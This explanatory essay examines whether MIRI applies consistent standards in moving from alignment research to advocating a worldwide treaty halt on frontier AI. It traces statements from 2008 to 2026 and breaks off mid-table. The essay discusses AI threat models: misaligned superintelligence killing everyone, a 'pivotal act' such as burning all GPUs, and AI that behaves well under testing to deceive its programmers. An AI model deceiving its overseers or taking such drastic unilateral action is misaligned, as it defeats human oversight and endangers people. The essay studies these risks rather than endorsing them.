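# MIRI's turn from alignment research to treaty advocacy, and whether it applies one standard to both

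## MIRI, the alignment problem and the question of consistent standards

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. For most of its existence it looked for technical ways to make such AI safe, but it now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building it. MIRI's leaders think the technical work will almost certainly fail in the time available, but that the world could still achieve an international ban. These judgements raise the question of whether they apply the same standard to both approaches.

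### The organisation and its people

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its purpose then was nearly the opposite of its purpose now. The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after he looked into how to give a machine good aims, a problem he then called "Friendly AI", and around 2003 the institute made this its main work.

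From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad). In 2013 it turned to Agent Foundations, theoretical research into how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices. From 2017 to 2020 it pursued a programme with more engineering. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, was the main author of most of the Agent Foundations agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. In December 2020 he concluded that the 2017–2020 programme had "largely failed". MIRI cut back its research, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

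MIRI's public voices are Yudkowsky and Soares, who is now its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Malo Bourgon, an engineer by training who joined in 2012, is chief executive and often speaks for MIRI to legislators. The organisation is small for its aims. MIRI (2025) reported about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon said the team that drafts treaty text has six people. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its reserves roughly tripled after a gift of $10 million from Dustin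 Moskovitz, another gift of $2.9 million and a fundraiser that brought in $3.4 million.

A charge of inconsistency has to identify who holds the double standard, because people at MIRI do not agree on everything. In *The Problem*, an introductory essay from MIRI, the research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that his figure is 75 per cent or more on some days and 25 per cent on others. In a footnote to the 2024 strategy update, Lisa Thiergart, then a colleague, disagreed with ranking policy above research. Comparing Yudkowsky's verdict on the technical problem with Bourgon's remarks about a treaty may therefore produce a contradiction that neither man holds. The better evidence is what one person has said about both subjects, or what MIRI has published in its own name.

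### Alignment, superintelligence and the halt

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including persuasion and strategy as well as mathematics. No such system exists yet. Bourgon warns that picturing an Einstein of every subject understates the gap, which he thinks is closer to the one between an average person and a mouse.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The difficulty begins with how engineers produce modern AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes how engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then let a fairly simple procedure adjust them while it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers determine how the system behaves, but nobody can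 read them as a programmer reads code.

MIRI divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment is the task of choosing the right goal, since a powerful system that carried out a badly chosen one could do great harm. Inner alignment is the task of getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because training works on behaviour that engineers can observe, and a system may behave well under observation without having the aims its makers wanted. Engineers normally deal with such gaps by trial and error, but Yudkowsky argues that this method fails at the "first critical try", the first operation of an AI able to kill everyone, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

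MIRI expects that safe methods exist in principle but suggests that finding them might take several generations of researchers. It is pessimistic about solving alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence.

The halt MIRI wants is an enforced, worldwide stop to frontier AI development (work on the most capable general systems), set up by international agreement between governments. MIRI's draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), proposes to stop dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. In Bourgon's outline, the United States and China would go first and bring in their allies. They would gather AI chips into data centres that both sides monitor, and ban training any system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit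 that some training runs already exceed.

MIRI writes on its home page that the halt should last "for as long as necessary", and Bourgon calls it a stopgap of perhaps 10 or 20 years. Alignment would therefore still have to be solved. The halt is meant to provide time for that, although Yudkowsky and Soares would rather leave the technical problem to people whose intelligence had first been enhanced through science.

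Bourgon is fairly confident that governments are technically able to carry out a halt, because very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But in May 2026 he said bluntly that the political will to adopt and enforce one did not seem to be there, and that he had no answer for how to get from the present situation to a consensus among world leaders.

### Two routes, two verdicts

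Neither route has a precedent, since nobody has aligned a mind more capable than its makers and no treaty has stopped a general-purpose technology from which companies and states expect so much profit and power. MIRI most readily compares such a treaty to nuclear arms control. Bourgon grants that arms control had an easier start, because the destruction of two cities had shown everyone the danger and the weapons promised little economic gain.

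Both routes also face a deadline, because neither a treaty nor an alignment method would be of use if it came after superintelligence. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6. Bourgon wants diplomacy to begin with small agreements, but he doubts that there are 10 or 20 years to build on them slowly.

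Yet MIRI judges the prospects of alignment and a halt differently. It calls the odds of successfully aligning a superintelligence built within the next decade "extraordinarily low". It describes the halt as "a large ask", but claims in the section heading that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position in their book, writing that the default outcome is lethal "but the situation is not hopeless", because people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence.

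Reaching different verdicts on two options doesn't by itself show that someone judged them by different standards. Suppose a woman has to reach a hospital in the next city by noon on a day of heavy snow, and can drive or take the train. She asks whether each would get her there on time in the forecast weather. She rejects driving because the police have closed a pass on the road, and chooses the train because the railway runs through a tunnel. She has applied the same standard to both and rightly reached different answers, because the routes differ. Someone who suspected her of a prejudice against cars would have to examine how she reached those answers.

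### Four checks of consistency

Judging two routes by consistent standards means using the same success criterion for both, allowing equally for favourable conditions, responding to evidence in the same way and making the same kind of claim about each.

The traveller would break the rule on success criteria if she judged the car by whether it reached the hospital but the train only by whether it left the station. For AI, a common criterion might be that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence. MIRI would break the rule if it judged alignment by whether humanity survives but the halt only by whether an agreement is signed.

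Favourable conditions are harder to keep equal, because a single "if" can introduce them unnoticed. For example, Bourgon told the Portuguese news agency Lusa, in ECO's *Abrandar IA é possível com intervenção dos governos* (2026), that given political will, a halt might even be easier than some of the measures states have taken over nuclear weapons, since uranium is a rock in the ground and the machines that make AI chips are far harder to build than centrifuges. Such a conditional claim is fair if alignment gets an equally generous condition, such as decades of time or the full support of the AI companies. MIRI has considered one such condition, money, and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could tell a sound solution from a fatal one. Its standards would be inconsistent if it imagined governments at their best for the halt but took the AI industry as it is for alignment.

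The same standard of evidence should apply to estimates of whether alignment can be solved and whether a halt can be achieved. By MIRI's account, alignment research has produced far too little, and the world has not agreed to a halt either. Someone who took slow research as proof that the problem is beyond us, but slow diplomacy as a reason to campaign harder, would be applying two standards. A consistent standard can still lower one estimate more than the other. MIRI worked on the technical problem for about twenty years and has campaigned for a halt only since 2023, so a lack of results is stronger evidence against the research effort.

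MIRI makes both absolute and comparative claims about whether a plan will work. "This will probably work" is an absolute claim. "This is more likely to work than the alternatives" is a comparative one, and it can be true of a plan that will almost certainly fail. In a status update of December 2024, MIRI (2024) made the absolute judgement that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". At the start of that year, it had written that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. The first half of that sentence is absolute and unfavourable, and the case for policy rests entirely on the comparison in the second half. It would be inconsistent to reject alignment because its chance of success is low and then present the halt as achievable merely because its chance is less low.

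A pair of estimates can pass all four checks and still be wrong, since a person can apply one bad rule quite evenly.

### Chance of success and tractability

"Achievable" can also conceal a difference between how likely a route is to succeed and how much good more work on it would do. Tractability is how much the chance of success rises with added effort. Take some invented figures, with the same extra $10 million going to each route:

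- Alignment: the chance of success rises from 10% to 10.1%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points.
- The halt: the chance of success rises from 4% to 5%, a gain of 1 percentage point.

In this example, alignment is more than twice as likely to succeed as the halt, but the halt is ten times as tractable. A donor who cared only about survival should therefore fund work on the halt, even if they expected it to fail. An organisation that spends seven or eight million dollars a year has good reason to think this way, so we cannot infer from MIRI's staffing how likely its leaders think a treaty is. Real figures would be harder to separate, because a halt that held would give researchers more time and so also raise the chance of alignment.

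### The competing readings

MIRI's position can be read in three main ways. MIRI may apply a single standard and reach different conclusions about alignment research and the treaty because the problems differ. It may apply two standards and give the treaty the easier test. Or it may see the halt as a last resort, chosen, whatever its chance of success, because the other options look worse, but describe it as a plan.

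A fourth view is that both estimates are too extreme, in which case the fault is overconfidence and a double standard matters less. Kraus defends the part about alignment. He argues that no one yet knows how difficult alignment will be, which makes Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster premature. He thinks it is equally premature for the sceptics to declare victory.

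## What MIRI said about coordination before and after 2023

Until 2023, MIRI's leaders ranked alignment above a halt, and Yudkowsky argued more than once that the world could not stop AI by agreement. Since then, MIRI has ranked a halt above alignment. This reversal is not a double standard if MIRI had good reason for it, and MIRI has given its reasons in public.

### The case against a halt in 2008

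Yudkowsky set out his early view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes (Yudkowsky, 2008). A draft is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so one defector or a small group can wreck it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to carry out a particular task.

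He thought a majoritarian strategy could sometimes work for people who had decades to spend on it. But he warned that history books make political movements look more effective than they are, because they focus on the ones that had an effect and leave out the great majority that didn't. He usually found local strategies more plausible. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He classed slowing a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy, and thought that stopping one altogether tended to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

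This pessimism came from his view that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so the first AI past some threshold might settle the outcome for everyone. If a single careless project could do that, good behaviour by most of the others would be of little use. Nor would it help for researchers to build only AIs below a fixed level of ability, since humanity would keep developing AI until someone built a superintelligence. He therefore favoured a local strategy, in which one team would get "Friendly AI" right at the first attempt, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

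By this classification, the halt MIRI now wants is close to the kind of plan Yudkowsky once called impossible. The conflict is less sharp if a coalition of strong states can find defectors and stop them. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects, but such a coalition could prevent defection without everyone's consent. MIRI's present proposal relies on this possibility, with the United States and China agreeing first and others following.

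In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also rejected the way he and Soares now prefer to end a halt, which is to leave Friendly AI to humans with enhanced intelligence. He refused to adopt a plan that would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than building AI. He feared that biology would be too slow and that regulators would not approve the experiments, but added that he might switch jobs if someone found a safer and easier way to augment people. His objection assumed that AI research would continue in the meantime. A halt would stop that research, so his two views are consistent, but only if the halt lasts as long as enhancement takes.

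### Falling hope in research, 2014 to 2021

In 2014, before Soares ran MIRI, the *Financial Times* reported his view that there was only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico the following year, he raised his estimate of humanity's chance of success to double digits, because the spirit of cooperation there had impressed him and some of the important people seemed to understand the problem. He later lowered his estimate when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people had understood less than he thought. So at least one of MIRI's leaders was adjusting his odds in both directions, based on evidence about cooperation, well before MIRI changed its strategy.

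When Soares said in December 2020 that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. The admission covered only that programme and left open whether some other technical approach might do better. He described MIRI as searching for plans that "may yet have a shot at working". Over the next two years, MIRI looked for such plans, kept its older research going on a small scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views.

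By late 2021 Yudkowsky had extended the verdict to the whole field. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone." He thought almost everybody in alignment was avoiding the hard central problems and doing work that would not help with a superintelligence. He still hoped for a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that contradicted his model of the situation. His ideas for preparing for one were still technical. For example, he wanted a group of trusted people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results.

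### "Death With Dignity", April 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Because he considered survival unattainable, he said people should try to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the probability that humanity survives divided by the probability that it does not, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to their base-2 logarithm. A project that adds one bit raises a 25 per cent chance of survival to 40 per cent, but it raises a 0.1 per cent chance only to about 0.2 per cent. It would earn the same dignity in both cases, although the gain in the chance of survival is about 150 times larger in the first. A pessimist can use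 the measure to compare projects that will probably all fail, but it does not show how little even the best of them may improve the chance of survival.

The date and the title led many readers to wonder how much of this was a joke. At the end of the post, Yudkowsky had an imaginary questioner ask whether it was all an April Fool's prank, and replied, "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI explained in a comment that only the title and that answer were jokes, and that the rest honestly described how Yudkowsky saw the situation and a frame of mind he found motivating. Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed the comment.

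The colleague also corrected several inferences readers had made about MIRI. A plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence on decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low, but not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5 per cent. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey a year earlier, and their estimates of the risk from AI were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. MIRI had also not given up, and was still willing to become more optimistic if things improved. That stated willingness makes its turn in 2023 easier to believe, since MIRI had said in advance that good news could change its mind.

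In asides about coordination, Yudkowsky denied that the problem was mainly one of getting people to listen. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also did not expect fear to help, because frightened people do not suddenly become more reasonable or make much more careful decisions.

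He also said that a person with a clever plan for saving the world should not act as if it will work merely because everyone dies otherwise. People who assume one convenient falsehood, he argued, tend to assume another when the next obstacle appears, and they end up planning for an extremely unlikely world. He added that if a plan in a complicated and untested domain seems at first to have a 40 per cent chance of working, it has no chance in real life. He was thinking mostly of technical plans, but having rival governments permanently monitor the world's computing power is also complicated and untested, so the same rule ought to apply to it.

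### Item 4 of "AGI Ruin", June 2022

Two months later Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, writing, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept a powerful AI that performed some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for perfect goals or proof of safety.

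He did not claim that this was impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a century in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Given 100 years and unlimited retries, researchers might find those ideas through ordinary science. He expected the combination of a time limit and the need to succeed on the first critical try to be fatal. Either one alone would be extremely dangerous by historical standards.

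He gave the reason for the time limit in item 4 on the list. People can't simply decide not to build AGI, he argued, because the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to as well. If all the powerful groups held back together, they would only postpone the date, unless hardware and software both stopped improving worldwide.

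Some invented numbers show why he insisted on both. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 64 times the computing power a small company can afford. Each year, better chips double what the company can buy, and better algorithms halve what the AI needs.

- If both kinds of progress continue, the company can build the dangerous AI in three years.
- If only one of them stops, it takes six years.
- If both stop, the company never gets there.

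The calculation does not include the large laboratories. Even if they had all signed a treaty in the first week, the small company would still arrive on schedule unless somebody stopped the progress it depended on or kept it from using that progress.

Item 4 is therefore an argument against restraint by the leading companies and against any treaty that binds only the most powerful states. It does not rule out every halt, since Yudkowsky stated the exception. He seems to have included it in 2022 to show how much people who proposed mere restraint were overlooking, but a year later he was demanding something very similar.

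The items that follow also explain what he had hoped alignment would achieve. Building one safe AI would not be enough, because others would go on to build unsafe ones. Someone would have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that stopped everybody else. His usual example was an AI that burned all the GPUs in the world. He did not recommend this, and used it only to indicate roughly how powerful such an AI would have to be. He rejected the idea that a weaker, safer system could perform a pivotal act.

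So the technical route, as Yudkowsky conceived it in 2022, also ended with stopping the rest of the world from building dangerous AI. An aligned machine would do this instead of governments acting under a treaty. The two plans had more similar goals than the words "alignment" and "coordination" suggest, and MIRI's later turn to treaty advocacy was partly a change of mind about who could achieve that goal.

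### The TIME article, March 2023

In March 2023 Yudkowsky published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" in *TIME*. He was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their largest systems for six months, which he thought was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said states should track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI later described the proposal as the minimum governments would have to do to keep the world from destroying itself.

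The article nearly meets the condition in item 4. Yudkowsky asked governments to control how people use hardware by closing the large computing clusters and tracking chips. On software, he asked for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years as algorithms became more efficient. The falling ceiling would compensate for better algorithms, but it would not stop researchers from inventing them.

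Such a ceiling becomes harder to enforce with time. In the example above, six years of better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous AI to one sixty-fourth of its original level, so the ceiling would have to fall at least as fast. Inspectors who had begun by watching a few giant data centres would then have to watch every small company. The ceiling could hold as long as the inspectors could keep up, but unlike a complete stop to research, it would not remove the time limit.

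The demand was also much larger than any plan Yudkowsky had thought feasible in 2008. In the article he was mainly stating what survival would require, rather than predicting that governments would do it. MIRI says that people's reactions persuaded it to work for the policy.

### The strategy update of January 2024

Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the reversal in January 2024. He wrote that the difficulties of making and enforcing an agreement were obvious, and that "until recently" MIRI had placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation". This refers to the pivotal act, in which an aligned AI would have stopped dangerous AI from spreading. MIRI had preferred this approach even though it saw little relevant technical progress.

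That seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's statement in April 2022 that humanity would obviously not solve alignment. The two statements are compatible if MIRI thought coordination was even more hopeless at the time. They also fit the range of opinion within MIRI. The colleague who explained the April Fool's post wrote in the same discussion that crucial good surprises were still most likely to appear in alignment, but said Yudkowsky might disagree.

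Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its public communication had made it more hopeful about persuasion.

He attributed the decline to the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. The models made it seem more plausible that humanity could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. He also repeated the judgement, which predated 2023, that the field was mostly working on questions unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Yudkowsky, at least, had very little hope left in alignment after April 2022, so rising hope in persuasion probably did more to reverse his ranking of the two.

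A reader who commented on the update doubted that the record of alignment research justified so much pessimism. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. A field can seem stuck for years and then advance suddenly. The objection weakens the argument that MIRI's long effort is evidence that the problem is hard, since the failures of a small group with common assumptions are closer to one failed attempt than to twenty. It is less effective against claims about whether the problem can be solved in time, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough like Einstein's will come.

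Another participant in that discussion, who wrote of MIRI as "we", acknowledged that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. The case for the halt has therefore always depended at least partly on pessimism about research.

Several events in 2023 gave MIRI more hope in persuasion. Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless* in February was better received than MIRI had expected, and his *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon took part in a forum at the US Senate, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened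 by asking those present for their probability of doom. Bourgon wrote that at the start of the year MIRI "would not have predicted this level of interest".

The surprise was real, and all this was evidence of attention, but it did not yet show that governments would give up a profitable and militarily useful technology or trust one another's inspections. Bourgon himself wrote that public opinion would have to shift further before the world took sufficient action, and he described "a glimmer of hope" in a situation that still looked bleak.

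The news about GPT-4 also counts against the halt, which the update doesn't address. If a dangerous AI requires few new algorithms, the treaty has less time to come into force, just as alignment research has less time to succeed. Stopping software research would also come too late to give much protection, so the halt would have to rely almost entirely on controlling hardware. Someone who lowers the odds of alignment because of GPT-4 should also lower the odds of a halt, though not necessarily by the same amount.

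Bourgon called policy efforts "like this" "very unlikely to save us", but it is not clear which efforts he meant. In the previous sentence, he had discussed what to do if policymakers were not immediately receptive to a halt: set precedents, and prepare measures that they could build on if they grew more alarmed, for example after a major AI disaster that fell short of extinction. He might have been calling only this preparatory work unlikely to succeed. But he added that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed, and a direct campaign for a halt would then be one of those plans. On either reading, he was not telling anyone to expect a treaty.

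MIRI's hope that a disaster might make politicians more receptive also departs from what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, when he expected fear to do little for people's judgement. MIRI has some grounds for the change, because in 2023 it found many of the public's responses to the warning sensible. However, the update describes responses to an article, so it isn't evidence that people would make sound decisions in an emergency.

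Bourgon proposed a fallback in case there was no will for a moratorium. Governments could build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. This requires less of politicians than a halt does, since they would not have to agree now that AI development should stop, but it would not stop development until they did agree.

MIRI acknowledged in the update's footnotes that its people had different levels of hope in technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares had both said that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. Soares favoured human enhancement partly because regulators would find it easier to judge, since the risks are much lower and it is clearer what counts as success than when someone claims an AI has become safe.

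In another footnote, someone signing as "Lisa" (evidently Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanks in the post) disagreed with the new priorities. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term with a push for regulation, but she thought its main strength over a longer period was research, and she wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. She favored research that would support regulators, such as working out safety standards and the measurements to base them on. She expected technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

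Thiergart also doubted that policy would succeed soon. She would rather build a consensus among companies and academics than hope for "substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. Her objection was about tractability, since she was asking where a small organisation with unusual skills could make the most difference. It does not depend on being more hopeful than Yudkowsky about solving alignment, so someone could share MIRI's ranking of the two routes and still agree with her about what MIRI should do.

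### From "most viable path" to "genuinely doable"

In its communications strategy of 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) stated the goal more bluntly. It wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late", and believed that nothing less would prevent a misaligned superintelligence from destroying humanity. Persuading governments would not be easy, "but we believe this is the most viable path". Like the second half of the January sentence, this claim compares the path with the alternatives. The first half of that sentence called success very unlikely. The closest MIRI came to repeating this in May was to remark that sufficiently sweeping laws did not seem close.

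The document does explain how MIRI thought persuasion could work. MIRI expected ordinary politics to weaken a halt into an ineffective compromise. It thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they came to believe that building a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore rejected the advice to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in politics, and save its credibility for smaller requests. Many other groups were already doing that, and some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something milder in public.

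This theory depends entirely on people in power changing their beliefs. MIRI did not expect to win over most recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. It planned to reach politicians and their advisers, particularly those with a national security background, as well as voters, because elected politicians want to please them. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It repeated the request for an off switch as a less dramatic measure to pursue in the meantime.

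In December 2024 MIRI again judged that alignment research had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster. Its tone about a halt became more encouraging as it addressed a wider public. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page on the question *Is the situation hopeless?* The answer given is "No", and the encouragement that follows includes the line "It doesn't look easy, but it looks genuinely doable."

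"Genuinely doable" is an absolute claim and the most favourable in the record. It is consistent with "very unlikely to save us" if "doable" means only that humanity is able to succeed, not that it probably will. But the page also calls the struggle one "we can win", and an ordinary reader would probably come away more hopeful than from Bourgon's sentence of January 2024. The authors may have become more confident, or they may have chosen their words to rouse people. The wording alone is not enough to tell which.

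On another page of the supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the practical terms of a halt, though in 2008 Yudkowsky had treated stopping a technology as impossible. They favour exceptions for medical AI, provided that it has adequate oversight and does not become dangerously general. The better governments could verify that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems, the more harmless uses they could permit, and the less people would lose from the halt.

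The most recent statements, from 2026, are more guarded than the supplement. In May, Bourgon admitted that the political will seemed to be missing, which is closer to his 2024 update than to the language of the book.

The table sets the main statements side by side. A dash means that the statement concerns only one of the two routes.

| Date and speaker | Stated hope in alignment | Stated hope in coordination |
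|---|---|---|
| 2008, Yudkowsky | Extremely difficult, but a local effort might do it | Stopping a technology tends to need an "impossible unanimous strategy" |
| December 2020, Soares | The 2017 research push has "largely failed"; MIRI is looking for other plans | – |
| Late 2021, Yudkowsky | No way out "through hard work alone" | – |
| April 2022, Yudkowsky | Humanity will not solve the problem | If two leading companies held back, a third would destroy the world |
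| June 2022, Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin* | Not on course to succeed in time on the first critical try | Joint restraint only delays the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop |
| March 2023, Yudkowsky in *TIME* | Not on course to be ready | A worldwide moratorium is the minimum required |
| January 2024, Bourgon for MIRI | Very unlikely to progress quickly enough | "Very unlikely to save us", but likelier than other plans |
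| May 2024, MIRI | – | "The most viable path" |
| December 2024, MIRI | Research has gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" | – |
| 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone | "Genuinely doable" |
| May 2026, Bourgon | – | Technically feasible, but the political will does not seem to be there |

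## MIRI's case that a halt is more achievable than alignment

MIRI has made its case for preferring a halt in pieces, in Yudkowsky's essays of 2022, in *The Problem*, and in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its strongest form the argument has six premises:

1. Alignment would count as solved if it gave humanity a significant chance of having any survivors, but researchers must achieve this on the first critical try and before a deadline.
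2. They are not on course to do so, because nobody has yet discovered methods that would work.
3. Governments could stop frontier AI development without any scientific discovery.
4. No state gains from a technology that kills its owner, so leaders who understand the danger will want a halt and help to enforce it.
5. Most leaders do not yet believe in the danger, but argument and events can change their minds.
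6. Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before.

MIRI concludes that a halt is more likely to keep people alive than an attempt to align a superintelligence built in the next decade or so.

### The bar for alignment

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky counts any survivors as success, which suggests that MIRI's pessimism about alignment does not come from demanding perfection. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from certain extinction to a significant chance of survival, and that a team that got that far could probably bring the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. If he is right, lowering the bar further would not help much.

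The first critical try is harder than it sounds because an AI can be dangerous well before it is godlike. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that could manipulate people as if they were machinery. Engineers can experiment on weaker systems first, but he gives two reasons to doubt that the results will carry over. First, nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so its good behaviour has to survive the move from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Second, many problems may not appear in weak systems at all. One example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem is about midway in the order of appearance, half of the problems will show up only after AIs have begun to deceive the people testing them.

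Yudkowsky still thinks that a century of unlimited retries would turn up simple solutions, and he compares them to a small change in neural network design. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a simple function. For decades, most researchers used the sigmoid, a curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. The signal that corrects the network during training therefore tends to fade as it travels back through the layers, and ten layers of sigmoids can weaken it by a factor of about a million. The function that largely replaced the sigmoid, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't weaken the signal. The ReLU is simple enough for a schoolchild to understand, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to build superintelligence before they find the equivalent for alignment.

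Like Yudkowsky, MIRI is pessimistic mainly about how much time and how many attempts researchers will get. For a fair comparison, a halt should therefore be judged by whether governments could bring it about in time, since nobody doubts that it is possible in principle.

### Why a halt needs no discovery

Yudkowsky and Soares trace AI progress to better chips, running more chips for longer, and better algorithms. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page of the supplement, they look for a way to stop each. They warn that they are not experts in international law and that their proposals are first drafts.

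Chips look easiest to control because only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the advanced ones, and a key machine they need comes only from the Dutch company ASML. The machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. The authors assume that training a leading AI takes more than 100,000 chips, each using about as much power as an American home. They roughly estimate that if a government hid its chips inside a mountain and ran them on diesel generators, 10,000 chips would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

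Algorithmic research is the weak point of a halt, because satellites cannot detect it. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, but admit the number could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. They would make it illegal to publish dangerous research. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. They expect these measures to slow algorithmic progress a great deal but not end it, and they think a halt becomes harder to arrange every month.

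All this would take an enormous amount of administration, but officials would know what they were trying to do and could often tell whether it was working. They would also get more than one attempt, whereas alignment researchers get only one at the step that matters most. An inspector who misses a data centre in March may find it in April, and the mistake is fatal only if somebody has completed a superintelligence in the meantime. The chance to correct mistakes is a good reason to consider a halt more achievable than alignment, although inspectors would have to keep up the work for decades.

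### How the expectation of death changes a race

MIRI thinks that building a superintelligence would be suicide because nobody is close to being able to control one. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the many people who expect some country to refuse a treaty or cheat on it are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that a reckless state might take that bet. Bourgon made a similar point to Clearer Thinking when he said that a superintelligence its owner could control might be very attractive to states.

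Game theory can make the difference exact. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, worked through some simple races with invented payoffs. In each race, two countries decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building reduces a country's payoff by 1 unit. A country that builds alone and keeps control of its AI takes 10 units from the other. If the AI kills everyone, each country loses 10. The table gives country A's payoffs, and country B's mirror them.

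| What leaders expect if anyone builds | A's choice | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B builds |
|---|---|---|---|
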